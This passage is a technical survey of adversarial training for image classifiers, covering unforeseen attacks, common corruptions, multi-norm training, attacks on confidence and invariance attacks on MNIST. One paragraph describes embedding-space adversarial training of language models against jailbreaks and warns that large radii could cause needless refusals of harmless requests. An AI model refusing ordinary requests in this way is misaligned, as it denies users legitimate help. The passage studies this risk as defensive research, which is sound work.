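The main test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* is ImageNet-UA, which averages scores for six attacks that defences are not supposed to be trained on. These are the l1, elastic and JPEG attacks, adversarial fog and snow, and Gabor noise, which covers the image with stripes whose direction and width the attacker can adjust. The table gives results for l-infinity and l2 training, with l2 radii converted to the 0–1 scale. An l2 change of 9.4, spread evenly over one of these large images, changes each value by about 6/255.

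| Training radius | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | l2 score | Average unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
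| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2, 0.6 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| l2, 1.2 | 85.9% | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| l2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| l2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| l2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

With l-infinity training, the average score against unforeseen attacks peaks at a training radius of 4/255 to 8/255 and is about ten points lower at 32/255. Robustness to l2 attacks peaks at 4/255 and falls further, from 73.6 to 41.9. Testing only with l-infinity attacks would not show either decline, because the l-infinity score keeps rising until 16/255 and then hardly changes.

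With l2 training, the average unforeseen score levels off at a radius of 9.4. The change from 50.7 to 50.5 is too small to count as a decline, though a radius larger than those tested might produce one. Robustness to l-infinity attacks is still rising slightly at the largest radius tested.

Lower clean accuracy cannot explain the whole decline under l-infinity training. The network trained at the largest l2 radius has lower clean accuracy but a higher average unforeseen score than any of the l-infinity networks. The researchers suggest that l-infinity training at large radii fits the network too closely to l-infinity changes, and they recommend l2 training as the baseline for ImageNet-UA.

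"Weaker" here means weaker than a network trained at a smaller radius. At 32/255, the l-infinity network still has more than twice the unforeseen score of the ordinary network. Compared with no adversarial training, training at 32/255 improves robustness to these attacks on average but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points.

The average can also hide differences between attacks. l2 training greatly improved robustness to five of the six unforeseen attacks, but not to fog. The six attack sizes include changes that people can easily see, and a few of the largest might confuse people too. Random variation is unlikely to explain the pattern, since repeating part of the experiment with new random seeds changed the results only slightly. Running the attacks for 50 steps instead of 200 also made little difference.

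Training methods that use no perturbation radius can also improve robustness to unforeseen perturbations. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised the average unforeseen score of a 50-layer network from 13.2 to 23.2. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither method lowered clean accuracy, but both scores are below the 30.7 of the network trained at an l-infinity radius of only 1/255.

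### Common corruptions

Blur, noise and fog can also occur without an attacker. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set, each at five levels of severity. Because no one optimises these corruptions against the network, they test its average behaviour instead of its worst case.

The usual view was that adversarial training did not help with common corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trace this view to studies that used published robust networks without adjusting the radius. In their own experiments, they trained 18-layer networks at seven l-infinity radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and eight l2 radii from 0.01 to 1.0, and averaged accuracy over all corruptions and severities.

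Accuracy on the corrupted images was about 74.5% with ordinary training. With l-infinity adversarial training, it peaked at 82.7% with a radius of 1/255 and was 73.8% at 8/255. The best l2 radius was 0.1, which gave 83.4%. Both of the best radii are far below the usual training radii of 8/255 and 0.5. Compared with ordinary training, the best l-infinity radius lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points and raised it on corrupted images by eight points.

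Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline to lower clean accuracy. A network that misclassifies more clean images will also misclassify more corrupted ones, so at some radius this loss outweighs the gain in stability. The peak probably occurs at a smaller radius than in ImageNet-UA because ordinary networks already classify most corrupted images correctly and so have more accuracy to lose than they do under optimised attacks.

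The results at 8/255 are less certain than the peak. The difference from ordinary training is less than a point, and an earlier study by Ford and colleagues found that the 8/255 network of Mądry and colleagues did better than an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the network and the training settings. They chose the best radii using the same 15 corruptions on which they reported results, but a check with separate corruptions led to the same choices.

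On ImageNet-100, the gains were much smaller. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with the best l-infinity radius and to 48.4% with the best l2 radius. The benefit also depends on the type of corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, l2 training raised average accuracy in all four groups of corruptions (blur, noise, weather and digital effects) but lowered it on fog and contrast changes.

The best radius is different again if the goal is well-calibrated confidence. The expected calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 16.6 points for ordinary training and 10.8 for training with a radius of 1/255, and it tended to keep falling at larger radii. A lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a better network, because a classifier that gave every class a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10 but no more accurate than chance.

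Training with a small radius can protect against random changes well beyond that radius, because it moves the nearest decision boundary further away. A random change of a given length points mostly in harmless directions, so it usually has to be much longer than an adversarial change to cross the boundary. This may explain why small radii help against typical corruptions, whose l2 length is about ten times the best training radius of 0.1, even though robustness to attacks does not extend nearly that far.

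Training on random noise can make a network overfit to one perturbation size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a length close to 0.05 × √3072, or 2.77, so nearly all the noisy copies lie at the same distance from the original. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on such copies had its lowest loss near that noise level and a higher loss with either less or more noise. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 80.5%. Training on half clean and half noisy images, with stronger noise, raised this to 85.0%. The comparison with adversarial training is unfair, however, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Adversarial training did not overfit to one distance, since its search covers the inside of the ball.

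### Bounded changes inside a network

Pixel distances match human judgement poorly. Shifting an image slightly can produce a large l2 change even though the image looks the same. Kireev and colleagues therefore also trained with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the internal features a network computes for two images. With one layer of features φ, the distance between x and z is ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖_2.

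Searching for the worst image within an LPIPS ball is expensive because no formula gives the projection back into the ball. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), changes the features directly:

max_{‖δ‖_2 ≤ ε} L(h(φ(x) + δ), y)

Here h is the part of the network after the layer φ. The search does not require that a real image produce the features φ(x) + δ, so the projection only has to shrink δ to the allowed length. The full method perturbs the features at several layers.

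RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than l2 training, and 48.8% on ImageNet-100. Adding RLAT to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 86.6% to 88.5%. Training with RLAT took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for an earlier method that searches for actual images.

Adversarial training can also perturb a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts pieces of text. Embeddings, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so PGD can search for small changes to them. Training finds the bounded change that makes the model most likely to comply with a harmful request, then adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) found that this also made models more robust to attacks that change the text of a prompt, which were not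 used in training. One version of the method adds a second loss on ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

A larger radius could cause more needless refusals, much as it can lower clean accuracy in image classifiers. A larger ball around the embeddings of a harmful request covers more of the rewordings an attacker might find, but it may also include harmless requests that use similar words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The model would then learn to refuse those as well. Comparing radii only by the number of successful attacks would favour the largest, because a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request. A fair comparison would also count refusals of harmless requests.

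### Conflicts between norms

Many studies compare norms at only one training radius, so they can show that robustness transfers poorly to other norms but not at which radius it transfers best. For example, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reports that an l-infinity network had little robustness to l1 attacks, but its results do not show whether a smaller training radius would have done better. Augustin and colleagues trained at two l2 radii and found that the larger one gave more robustness to l-infinity attacks, but robustness could peak at a still larger radius.

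Robustness may transfer poorly partly because different attacks produce different patterns of perturbation. Liang and colleagues found that the norm, the loss and the search method affect how many values an attack changes and how it spreads the change over them. They warn that a network trained with PGD in one norm may be robust only to the patterns that appeared in training.

In some problems, no training method could give robustness in two norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for data with one strong feature and many weak ones, much like the Gaussian example. Their argument works for the example too, with an l-infinity attack of 0.2 and an l1 attack of 2:

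1. The l-infinity attacker takes an input from the first class and lowers every weak feature by 0.2. Their means change from 0.1 to −0.1, and the strong feature keeps its mean of 1.
2. The l1 attacker takes an input from the second class and raises the strong feature by 2. Its mean changes from −1 to 1, and the weak features keep their means of −0.1.
3. The altered inputs now have exactly the same distribution, although they come from different classes. Any answer that is right for one class is wrong for the other.
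4. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the average accuracy under the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

This limit applies to every classifier, including nonlinear ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. If the strong feature is a single pixel and the attacker can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction, that pixel can land in any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions loses the strong feature, which it needs to resist l-infinity attacks.

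They caution that their data are much simpler than real images and do not show that such conflicts are inevitable in practice. The conflict also depends on the radii, because with smaller attacks the two altered distributions no longer coincide and a classifier can do better than chance against both.

### Training on several norms at once

A designer who expects several kinds of attack can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh describe two ways to do this. In "max" training, the algorithm runs every attack on each image and trains only on the result with the highest loss. This models an attacker who can choose the most harmful kind of change for each image. In "avg" training, the algorithm trains on all the results and averages their losses. If the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks on an image reach losses of 0.4, 1.2 and 0.7, "max" uses only the l2 result, and "avg" uses all three, with an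 average loss of about 0.77.

Running a separate attack for each norm multiplies the computation needed for the search. An efficient l1 attack is also harder to design, because the steepest l1 step changes only one value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh's l1 attack instead changes all the values with the largest gradients by equal amounts, then projects the result back into the l1 ball.

Networks trained against several attacks were less robust to each attack than networks trained for that attack alone, usually with 5 to 10 percentage points more error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together went much worse on MNIST. The network seemed robust in all three norms under gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that use no gradients. Training had masked the gradients that l1 and l2 attacks rely on, even though it used many steps to search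 for adversarial examples.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* also reports results for "max" training. Training on l-infinity attacks of 8/255 and l2 attacks of 9.4 took twice as much computation as l2 training alone, but raised the average unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.8. A network trained on l-infinity attacks of 8/255 and l1 attacks of 1,200 scored 44 against l-infinity and 62 against l1, while a network trained only on the l1 attacks scored 59 and 87. Adding l-infinity attacks therefore reduced robustness even to l-infinity attacks. The separate results for each norm do not explain why, but a conflict between the norms alone would probably not lower both scores, so the joint training may simply have worked badly.

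Maini and colleagues search all the norms in a single attack. Their method, multi steepest descent, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), starts each step from the current change δ and computes one candidate for each norm p:

δ_p = Π_p(δ + v_p(δ))

Here v_p is the steepest step in norm p, and Π_p projects the result into that norm's ball. The method keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from there. The search can therefore switch norms at each step, whereas "max" training completes a separate attack in each norm before choosing one.

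Croce and Hein's extreme norms adversarial training requires less computation. It fine-tunes a network that is already robust in one norm, using only the two extreme norms, l1 and l-infinity. Three passes through the training data on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, were enough to make the network robust in all three norms, even if it previously had no robustness in one of them. Fine-tuning one of the large l-infinity networks of Gowal and colleagues set a new record for robustness to all three norms on CIFAR-10.

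A short calculation shows why the l2 attacks may be unnecessary. Suppose that the network is linear near an image, with weights w. An attack then lowers the margin of the right class by at most

- 12 · max|w_i| for an l1 radius of 12
- (8/255) · Σ|w_i| for an l-infinity radius of 8/255
- r · ‖w‖_2 for an l2 radius of r

Since ‖w‖_2² is never more than max|w_i| · Σ|w_i|, the larger of the effects of the l1 attack (radius 12) and the l-infinity attack (radius 8/255) is at least √(12 × 8/255) · ‖w‖_2, or about 0.61 · ‖w‖_2. A linear network that withstands both attacks therefore also withstands any l2 attack with a radius up to about 0.61, which is more than the usual 0.5. Real networks are only approximately linear, so this is not guaranteed for them.

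Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for the same reason, a linear classifier that withstands l1 and l-infinity attacks separately also withstands any combination whose shares of the two radii add up to 100%, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly. However, combining l-infinity noise with rotations and shifts produced a stronger attack, so training on each kind of change separately is not always enough.

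### Rejecting changed images

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz et al., 2019) aims to have altered images rejected instead of classified correctly. For an unaltered picture of a frog, the training target is a probability of 100% for frog. As the alteration grows towards the training radius, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes, the target halfway between these two is 55% for frog and 5% for every other class. The system rejects any image on which the network's confidence is below a threshold.

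Ordinary adversarial training requires the network to be right everywhere in the ball but gives it no target outside, so an attacker with a slightly larger radius may find confident mistakes. Stutz and colleagues instead trained the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, and this low confidence can continue beyond the ball. They trained only on l-infinity attacks, but robustness also improved against larger l-infinity changes, l2 and l1 attacks, attacks that change only a few pixels, and attacks on the frame around the picture. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

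The evaluation used seven attacks designed to raise the network's confidence directly, with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result across all of them. Targeting confidence matters because an attack designed only to cause a wrong answer could stop at one with low confidence, which the system would reject.

The results are not directly comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, because rejecting a slightly altered image of a frog counts as a success here, although it is a failure if the user needs an answer. As with ACET, an attacker can alter familiar images so that the system rejects them, and confidence-calibrated training even makes the network less confident on such altered images.

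### Attacks on confidence without a change of class

An attacker can also damage a system that relies on confidence without changing any of its predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which is unrelated to ACET and ACERT. ACE lowers the network's confidence on images it classifies correctly and raises it on those it gets wrong, so the attacker needs to know the true labels or have a good guess at them. If a step would change the predicted class, the attack halves the step and tries again.

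To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv rank the images by confidence, compute the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and average these rates. Lower is better, and a random ranking would give the network's ordinary error rate. They test EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet network, and a version of it trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. The table gives the average error when the attacker has full access to the network. The ordinary error rates are 22.3% and 23.4%, and the attack doesn't change them.

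| l-infinity attack radius | Ordinary network | AdvProp network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.00005 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| 0.0005 | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| 0.005 | 55.3% | 57.0% |

At a radius of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, both networks ranked images much worse than chance. Almost all of the ordinary network's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. They suggest this is because such training concentrates on changes large enough to cross a class boundary. They also suggest that training with a variety of smaller radii, or with ACE itself, might help.

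Their own figures are more mixed. At a radius of 0.0005, the attack raises the average error by 22 points for the ordinary network and by seven for the AdvProp network, but the benefit disappears at 0.005. AdvProp is also an unusual form of adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues describe it as training on both clean and altered images, with separate normalisation layers for each, and using only the layers for clean images at test time. The result for this one network may therefore not hold for networks trained only on altered images, and it does not show how the damage depends on the training radius.

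## Perturbations that change the true class

Robust accuracy counts a network as correct when it keeps its original answer, even if the perturbation has changed the image's true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such changes to MNIST digits. Networks designed to resist attacks failed to detect these changes more often than an ordinary network did. Radii in this section use the l-infinity norm unless stated otherwise, with image values between 0 and 1.

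### The argument against large radii

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Adversarial training demands one answer throughout the ball around each training image.
2. A large enough ball contains images that people would put in a different class.
3. A network that meets the demand is therefore wrong on those images.

The first premise follows from the min-max objective, in which every altered image keeps its original label. The second is a factual claim whose truth depends on the norm, the radius and the image. The conclusion covers only networks that predict the same class throughout the ball. Many networks don't, and their changed predictions may sometimes be correct.

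Suppose images are points on a line, with a frog at 0 and a ship at 0.6. With a radius of 1, the ball around the frog contains the ship. If both are training examples, the network is trained to label the point 0.6 "frog" for the first and "ship" for the second. Let p be the probability it gives to "frog" at that point. An attacker can move the frog there, so the loss is at least −ln p on the frog and −ln(1 − p) on the ship. The average of these bounds is lowest at p = 0.5, so training cannot bring the average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. With nine frogs at 0 and one ship at 0.6, the average is lowest at p = 0.9, so the network labels the ship a frog.

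If the training set contains the frog but not the ship, no conflict arises during training. The loss can fall almost to zero, and the network then confidently misclassifies any ship at 0.6.

### The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues compare a network f with an oracle O, which gives each input its true class or marks it as impossible to label. In experiments, a group of people plays the part of the oracle. For an image x that the network classifies correctly, they define two kinds of adversarial example within a radius ε:

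- A sensitivity example is an image z for which f(z) differs from f(x), on the assumption that the true class has stayed the same. Ordinary attacks look for these.
- An invariance example is an image z for which f(z) equals f(x), although O(z) is a different class from O(x).

The smallest change that gives x a new class has the size

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is a class other than O(x) }

A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image of x's own class is closer to x than any image of another class. The l_p norms are not aligned for photographs. In one ImageNet example, a change of l2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

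Where the distance is misaligned, the nearest image x₂ of another class is closer to x than some image x₁ of the same class. The training radius then has one of two effects:

- At a radius below ε*(x), training demands nothing at x₁, so the network may get x₁ wrong.
- At a radius above ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, so a network that keeps one answer throughout the ball must get x₂ wrong.

No radius rules out both errors, but a large radius forces an error while a small one only permits one. The result also requires the network to be correct at x and fully robust within the ball.

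The theorem limits what the training objective can achieve but does not determine whether a good classifier exists. A classifier that always matched the oracle would make neither error. By contrast, the limit that Tramèr and Boneh proved for attacks in two norms holds for every classifier.

An aligned distance, under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, would remove the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, one could store a single labelled example of each class and always classify a new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

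### Features that are too robust

A network trained at an excessive radius can still do well on a benchmark. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simplified dataset in which each input has a true class of +1 or −1. The first feature is always half the class value, +0.5 or −0.5. The second feature is +1 or −1, and in the world at large it might match the class 50.5% of the time, barely more often than chance. But people who build datasets remove unusual examples, which can strengthen accidental patterns. In the cleaned data, the second feature might match the class 95% of the time.

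A classifier that uses only the second feature then has 95% accuracy on the cleaned data. It keeps this accuracy under any attack smaller than 1, which cannot turn +1 into a negative number. Yet a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true class, and the classifier does not react. Its measured robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99 is 95%, while an attacker who may change the true class can make it wrong on every input. (Their model has further weak features, which make ordinary classifiers vulnerable to small changes.)

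They give a similar feature for MNIST. The number of pixels brighter than half the range helps to predict the digit 8, and this feature is robust to perturbations of 0.4. MNIST contains only centred and straightened digits, so even unlimited data of this kind might never include the images that show why relying on the pixel count is a mistake.

### How the MNIST attacks work

The attacks search for a small change that gives a digit a new class, without using any network. Each starts with a test image, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits. An algorithm rotates the training images by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slants them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. These edits should not change which digit a person sees. The algorithm then picks the edited image closest to the test image.

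One version limits the l0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. For an 8 whose closest image is a 3, the algorithm marks the pixels where the two differ by more than half the range of pixel values, and groups them into clusters. Only some clusters matter, such as the strokes that close the loops of the 8. The algorithm tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative model of digits to score how plausible each result is as a 3. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

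The l-infinity version uses a target digit that suits the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards the target image by at most the radius. At a radius of 0.4, a black pixel of value 0 that is white in the target becomes a grey 0.4, while a pixel of 0.9 whose target value is 0.7 becomes 0.7.

Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images with the l0 attack and 100 at each of the l-infinity radii 0.3 and 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand, using a program that enforced the limit on each pixel.

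### How people labelled the images

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a class other than the original. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

The l0 attack changed the true class of 55% of the images. The automated l-infinity attack changed it for 21% at a radius of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while editing by hand changed it for 26% and 88% at the same radii. At 0.4, the automated attack missed most of the possible class changes, so its failure to change an image's class is weak evidence that no perturbation within the radius can.

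### Agreement between networks and people

The table covers an undefended network and five defended ones. The first figure in each entry is the share of successful invariance attacks on which the network gave the new label people chose. The second is ordinary robust accuracy, scored against the original labels. The l0 robust accuracies allow 25 changed pixels. Binary-ABS is a version of the ABS defence that first turns every pixel black or white, and l0-Sparse is a defence against attacks on a few pixels.

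| Network | l0 | l-infinity, 0.3 | l-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 51% / 0% |
| l0-Sparse | 38% / 45% | 19% / 8% | 27% / 0% |
| ABS | 58% / 43% | 14% / 8% | 18% / 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% / 63% | 0% / 77% | 8% / 60% |
| PGD, l-infinity radius 0.3 | 56% / 0% | 0% / 92% | 16% / 7% |
| PGD, l2 radius 2 | 27% / 40% | 5% / 1% | 19% / 0% |

Every defended network agrees with people less often than the ordinary network does in all three columns. The two networks most robust to l-infinity attacks at 0.3 never agree with people on the changed images at that radius. The ordinary network agrees with people less often at 0.3 than at 0.4 because the successful attacks at 0.3 make smaller changes, which are less likely to alter a network's answer.

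The relationship is weaker for l0 attacks, where ABS is slightly more robust than the l2 network (43% against 40%) but agrees with people twice as often. The samples are also small. The percentages for 0.3 are consistent with a set of 21 images, so the gap between 33% and 0% would be seven images.

A network can have both faults at once. The l2 network has no robust accuracy at 0.4, so for every image some change within that radius leads to a wrong prediction, yet its prediction also stays the same under most of the changes that alter the digit.

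### The effect of the training radius

To isolate the training radius, Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture with PGD at l-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4. A larger radius led to lower agreement with people on the l-infinity invariance attacks. Training at l1 radii from 0 to 15 had the same effect on the l0 attacks. Ordinary robust accuracy moved the other way:

| Test radius | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 | Trained at 0.3 | Trained at 0.4 |
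|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 6% | 92% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 90% |

Adversarial training provides little robustness beyond the training radius, but the invariance it produces extends further. The network trained at 0.2 has only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it does worse than the ordinary network on invariance attacks of 0.3 and above.

Robustness to an attacker who may use either method matters more than agreement alone. At a radius of 0.3, PGD succeeds on 8% of images against the network trained at that radius, and hand editing changes the true class of 26%. The two methods together can therefore succeed on at most 34% of images, whereas PGD alone succeeds on every image against the ordinary network. Training at 0.3 is still a large improvement at that radius.

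Adversarial training at radius 0.4 brings little benefit. The network trained at that radius keeps its original answer under PGD on 90% of images, but hand editing within the radius changes the true class of 88%. At least 78% of images must therefore fall in both groups, and the network misclassifies the edited versions of those images. These calculations combine figures from different samples of test images, and more skilful editing could raise the share of changed classes at either radius.

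### A certified network at 0.4

CROWN-IBP, a certified training method, produced an MNIST network with proven accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated invariance attacks at that radius, successful or not, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

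A network that never changes its answer would get these scores, because people saw a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the edited ones. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels. Measured against those labels, a classifier that always agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of only about 12% at this radius, because it would rightly change its answer somewhere in the ball around the other images. A high certified accuracy at 0.4 therefore suggests that the network keeps its answer even where people see a different digit.

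### Earlier invariance attacks

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced invariance attacks, with no limit on how much the image could change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal values to the one image that produces them. Some of these values are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining values of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. This worked on MNIST and ImageNet, and a gradient-based version worked on a standard 152-layer network.

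None of this involved adversarial training, so ordinary networks can also be excessively invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use the remaining evidence. They address this by training a second classifier to predict the class from the values the network ignores, and penalising the network whenever that classifier succeeds.

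*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the limited attacks on MNIST. These attacks already succeeded 55% of the time for l0 and 21% of the time for l-infinity at radius 0.3. The robust networks agreed with people on less than 58% of the successful l0 attacks and less than 5% of the successful l-infinity attacks.

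The 2019 paper also gives simple cases of the problem. For example, a network that turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5 is unaffected when pixels change from 0.1 to 0.49, although a person may see a new grey stroke. Thresholding can then make an image of a 1 identical to an image that people read as a 4 before the network classifies them.

In another example, the two classes are spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier measures the length of an input but ignores 10 of the dimensions, and it still classifies nearly all random test points correctly. Ignoring those dimensions makes it vulnerable to two kinds of attack. An attacker can exploit its invariance by taking a point on the inner sphere with no component in the ignored dimensions and adding a component there of length √(1.3² − 1²), or about 0.83. The point is then on the outer sphere, but the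 classifier's answer stays the same. The attacker can also exploit its sensitivity by moving a point along the outer sphere until so much of its length lies in the ignored dimensions that the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere.

Adversarial training may reduce invariance to perturbations of unlimited size. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which it was hard to find images of different classes that gave a robust network similar class scores. They see no contradiction with their own result, which concerns only the predicted class within a bounded ball and not the network's internal values.

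### Would a smaller radius avoid the conflict?

Designers can avoid the forced error by choosing a radius below ε*(x). If no change within 0.1 alters a digit's true class, a network that is robust to 0.1 makes no mistake by keeping its answer within that radius.

Even so, in the MNIST experiments, networks trained at radii below 0.1 were already more vulnerable than the ordinary network to the invariance attacks at larger radii. This doesn't follow from the formal argument, because training at 0.1 doesn't constrain how a network classifies an image 0.3 away. Training may remove fragile features that would have let the network detect the new digit. The result is based on a few dozen changed images. The errors also lie outside the radius at which the designer claims robustness, so a small radius keeps that claim accurate but doesn't protect against larger edits.

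The safe radius also varies between images. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, compared pictures under the same attacks and found that high-contrast ones kept their apparent class at large radii, while low-contrast ones lost it at smaller radii. A change of 16/255 is small compared with the difference between a black shape and a white background, but it can turn a grey shape on a slightly lighter background into a different shape. Contrast is therefore one reason to fit the radius to each image, as adaptive methods do.

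### Are the MNIST radii unusually large?

The MNIST radii are far larger than the usual CIFAR-10 radius, so the MNIST figures do not carry over directly to colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at such radii, and they expect the same problem on other datasets once training improves.

Photographs can change class at much smaller radii than digits, whose strokes are nearly pure white on black. Tramèr and colleagues cite three examples. A change of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Changes of 25/255 reliably misled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images, and 32/255 is enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. Some defences already aim for robustness at 32/255. In the RATIO experiments, features of the target class appeared at an l2 radius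 of 1.0.

There is less evidence at 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues treat changes of this size as imperceptible on CIFAR-10 and assume that they never alter the class. For images of house numbers, they lower the limit to 4/255 because many of the images have low contrast. Balaji and colleagues, however, give an example of a bird image whose surrounding ball of radius 8/255 contains images of deer.

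People can probably see perturbations at this radius. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw five versions of each of ten photographs, one unaltered and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They almost always missed the smallest changes, but noticed most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

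The participants knew that some images were altered and had seen examples, so people who don't expect an attack would probably notice fewer of them. The photographs were also seven times as wide and high as CIFAR-10 images, which may make patterns of noise easier to see. More importantly, participants were asked whether an image had been altered, not which bird it showed. A person can see the noise at 8/255 and still name the bird correctly. The study undermines the claim that perturbations of 8/255 are invisible, but it is not evidence that they change the true class.

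### Is the distance measure to blame?

Another reply is that the conflict is real but the norm causes it. Robustness to changes that people consider irrelevant is desirable, and the conflict arises only because an l_p ball also contains relevant changes. Tramèr and colleagues largely agree, since their theorem depends on the mismatch between distance and meaning. This does not settle the matter, though, because they also prove that anyone who had a perfectly aligned distance would already have a perfect classifier.

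An imperfect correction can still help. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts each digit slightly and then adds an l-infinity change. This forces the network to ignore position instead of relying on the accidental regularities of centred digits. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the radius grew, as expected if some of the altered digits belong to another class. The networks also agreed with people more often on the invariance attacks at radius 0.4, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

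### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues call a perturbation oracle-invariant if people would keep the original label and oracle-sensitive if they would not. Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), tries to separate the two during training. It targets a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some perturbed images look unchanged and others look partly like a different class.

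Nobody can label millions of altered images during training, so OA-AT relies on how each change is made. Attacks on a robust network at a large radius tend to add features of another class, and the method treats these changes as oracle-sensitive. To make oracle-invariant changes, it searches for the δ that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

LPIPS is a perceptual distance based on a network's internal features. The penalty λ steers the search away from changes that make the image look different. OA-AT computes LPIPS with a running average of the network it is training, because an adversarially trained network is better at separating these changes from those that leave the image looking the same than the ordinary network used in earlier work.

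The training loss has the same form as TRADES, with a weight β:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x + δ) ‖ target)

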